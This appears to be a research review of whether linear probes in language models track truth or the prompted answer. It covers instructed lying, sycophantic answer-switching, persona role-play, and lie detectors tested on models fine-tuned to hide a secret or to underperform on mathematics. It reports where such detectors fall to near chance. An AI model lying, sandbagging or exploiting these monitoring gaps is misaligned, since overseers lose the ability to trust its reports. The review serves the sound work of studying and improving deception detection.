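When a model judges plain statements, what is true, what the model has learned to be true, and the answer the prompt calls for are usually the same. A direction estimated from such statements could follow any of the three. They differ when the model is instructed to lie, given a user's mistaken opinion, or assigned a role with outdated beliefs. In several such experiments, directions have partly followed the answer the prompt called for, even when the activations still contained the facts.

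### Instructions to deceive

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had models label factual statements "True" or "False" under a prompt to be honest, a neutral prompt, and a prompt to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the deceptive prompt and still labelled 92% of these statements correctly.

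For both Llama and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Long and colleagues fitted separate probes for each of three prompts, using the activation just before the answer. The probes accurately predicted the answer that each prompt called for. The deceptive prompt calls for the opposite of the truth, but reversing every label only reverses the sign of a linear probe's weights, so a probe for the requested answer is exactly as accurate as a probe for the facts. The result therefore shows that the activations still separate true statements from false ones, but not whether the direction has flipped.

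Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual signal and switches its answer in later layers, because a single mid-layer hyperplane predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. But a single direction that did this would score true statements high under the honest prompt and low under the deceptive one, so it would track the answer instead of the facts. To test whether a single direction does this, they would have to apply the honest-prompt probe, unchanged, to activations from the deceptive prompt.

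They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. On statements about cities, Llama's average features under the deceptive prompt differed sharply from those under the honest prompt around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts gave similar averages. These averages pool true and false statements, so an instruction that shifted every activation by the same amount would produce the same difference without affecting how the model separates true from false.

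### Sycophancy and inverted expectations

Ying and colleagues built a test from a model's own sycophantic answers. They asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked them again after a biography in which the user claims expertise and states a preferred answer. An answer counts as a lie if the model switches from its original choice to the user's. In the control, the biography and question are the same, but the user prefers a different answer and the model keeps its original choice.

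Probes fitted to ordinary factual claims had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although the same probes transfer well among ordinary kinds of truth. One explanation is that the model represents sycophancy differently from other falsehoods. Another is that some of the answers aren't lies. A user's claim to have a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that the user is right, so a model that defers may have changed its estimate of the correct answer. The labels record only that the answer changed, which would happen under either explanation.

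The failure is less severe in base models, which haven't been trained to act as chat assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the chat version. If the scores are Gaussian, the separation $d'$ falls from about 0.9 to 0.4. The 8B model shows a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.59, and Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen models. They suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

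In their other test, the expected statements are false rather than true. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. A false statement counts as honest because it is expected, and a true statement counts as a lie.

Under these labels, a probe that followed only the facts would score near 0, and one that followed only expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary claims scored about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted data and tested on ordinary claims had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it ranked a false claim above a true one about 72% of the time. It had mostly, but not completely, learned the facts with the labels reversed.

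As with affirmative and negated sentences, the sign of the dot product of the two differences of means determines whether a difference-of-means direction transfers or reverses. The dot product is the same whichever dataset is used for training, so with this method both transfer results would fall on the same side of 0.5. The reported results, 0.55 and 0.28, fall on opposite sides. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, which also adapts to the noise in its training data, and this may explain the asymmetry.

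### Probes as lie detectors

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) turned a prompt contrast of this kind into a detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and fitted a logistic probe to tell the two conditions apart. The label depends only on the instruction, so the statements' truth can't help the probe.

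The detector averages the probe's score over the tokens of a response. Its threshold is set so that it flags only 1% of ordinary chat responses, and at that setting it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in the released code for setting the threshold. With the error corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this probe with three other detectors. The first, their own probe Did-You-Lie, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" The second classifies the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes–no questions. The third is another language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning and answer.

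They first asked models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability index. The best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of these models, still reached only 91% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers.

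They then trained 13 models to hide something. For example, one set acts as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The medians below compare these models with the original models when prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
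| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two activation probes have the same AUROC on the trained models, so the large gap in their accuracy comes from their thresholds. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 68%, which the Did-You-Lie probe nearly reaches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe does little better than guessing, and roughly half of its lost accuracy comes from a threshold that no longer fits.

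The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was still close to chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, so it doesn't detect this kind of lie in either case. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning.

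A detector can still be useful if it tracks misbehaviour in general instead of belief. *SynthDeception* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that probes trained on a large deception dataset can catch deception and sabotage in test environments better than monitors that see only a model's actions. Cooney and colleagues distinguish this modest use from a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", which they consider far beyond current detectors.

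### Evidence of what the model believes

Under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, in which case it is lying. It may also have come to represent the sky as green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex. A probe that doesn't flag the statement as a lie is wrong if the model still represents the sky as blue, but right if the model now represents it as green. Without evidence about the model's belief, a researcher can't tell whether the probe missed a lie or the statement was mislabeled as one.

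Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own models, they kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. Such reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of belief, because the training examples included it and the models could have learned to imitate it.

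They therefore also checked whether the models used the belief on unfamiliar tasks, since a reflex tied to the training questions wouldn't carry over to them. One task asked for a French translation of a first-person sentence, in which the participle takes a feminine ending if the speaker is a woman. The models with a gender secret acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The models trained to underperform on mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

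Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can already detect. The model that reads written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the tests contain only lies that are visible in the reasoning.

Researchers usually infer what a model believes from its answer under a neutral prompt, but that answer is weak evidence of what the model represents under a different prompt, such as one that tells it to lie. Levinstein and Herrmann argued more generally in a forum post, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, that everything in the prompt can affect the response, so no prompt can reveal what the model thinks independently of context.

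### Personas

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, prompted Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The outputs of truth probes also shifted towards "true" on the same false beliefs.

Ghosh then tested whether the shift along the truth directions causes the changed answers by removing those directions from the activations. This reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. The scores of a probe at the position of the answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that some other feature produces the answers, and reports similar results for full sentences and for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

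The conclusion depends on how well the probes' directions match the ones that the model uses. Let $\delta$ be the change that the persona causes in an activation, $r$ the direction along which the answer depends on the activation, and $\hat w$ the probe's direction with length 1. Removing $\hat w$ eliminates this share of the effect:

$$\frac{(r\cdot\hat w)(\hat w\cdot\delta)}{r\cdot\delta}$$

If the persona moves activations straight along $r$, the share is the squared cosine between $r$ and $\hat w$. The truthfulness classifiers that Sadeghi and Becker tested had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so the share would be 6% to 21% if the model's answers depended on the difference of means. Ghosh's result is good evidence that the answers don't depend mainly on the directions the probes found, but they could still depend on a truth signal that those probes captured poorly.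 Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in at least four model families but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares two kinds of false claims for each of 15 historical personas. The person would have accepted the first kind, though they are false today, and rejected the second kind, which cover the same topics. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the ether transmits light but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

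When the model was prompted to play a persona, the probe scored the accepted falsehoods higher than the rejected ones for all 15 personas, so its readings moved in the same direction as Ghosh's. But it still scored the accepted falsehoods as mostly false. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to play each persona, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Era beliefs scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before the fine-tuning, while facts that are true today and were accepted at the time scored 0.86.

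The fine-tuned personas also gave up their beliefs easily. When a user objected that many experts disagree, they stood by 14% of the era's false beliefs and 65% of the claims that are also true today. The second figure is a useful baseline because models often give way to any objection. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers reported on its Alignment Science Blog that prompted models abandon implanted facts under pressure, while beliefs instilled by training on synthetic documents persist.

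Heavier training had larger effects. A procedure for instilling a character raised the scores of era beliefs by 0.12, and those models defended 62% of the beliefs. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly misaligned, raised the scores of claims such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. A model trained this way defended 56% of its false claims on a range of topics. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model because this training can rotate the truth direction. The truth directions before and after training on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.58.

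### Which readings remain open

The persona results may mean that the model keeps its representation of the facts and that ordinary probes mix this representation with a signal for the answer the prompt calls for. The best evidence for this comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, in which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected answers from models playing 15 characters, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and paired them with the correct answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

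A probe can separate these answers by detecting the persona prompt, because only the false answers have one. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt. In two other tests, truth conflicts with another property. In one, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. In the other, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but isn't told to say it. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B, and a high score means the probe tracks factual truth.

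| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance | Truth against the character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.791 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.747 |
| Did-You-Lie questions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 0.993 |
| Factual statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

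The first three probes rank a wrong answer in the requested format above a correct answer in the wrong format, so compliance affects them more than truth does. The character's private belief affects them much less. When both answers follow the persona prompt, the second and third probes do worse than chance.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. They added yes–no questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that truth and compliance no longer coincide throughout the training data. Adding negated sentences is the same remedy. They acknowledge that the perfect score on compliance was expected after this training. But the training data contained no flat-earther or medieval-physician characters, so the 0.976 is strong evidence that the facts remain linearly readable while a model plays a character who denies them.

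This is consistent with Ghosh's finding, because a persona can raise the scores of both true and false answers without changing which score higher. Compliance isn't the whole explanation. In Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests of confounding properties, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Some other, unidentified property must reverse its ranking.

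A second reading is that the model represents both the facts and the persona's view of a claim, and that some probes pick up both. The scores of 0.75 and 0.79 in the last column are compatible with this. Ghosh's experiment can't distinguish the two readings, because the answer expected of a scholar of 1500 is also what that character believes.

A persona may instead change what the model represents as true while the model plays the part. Sturgeon and colleagues' results make this unlikely for light role-play and more plausible after heavier training. They point out that, in that case, a model that contradicts itself between contexts may have changed its beliefs instead of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the issue by counting any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's answer as a lie, whatever the persona believes, because users see the same false content either way.
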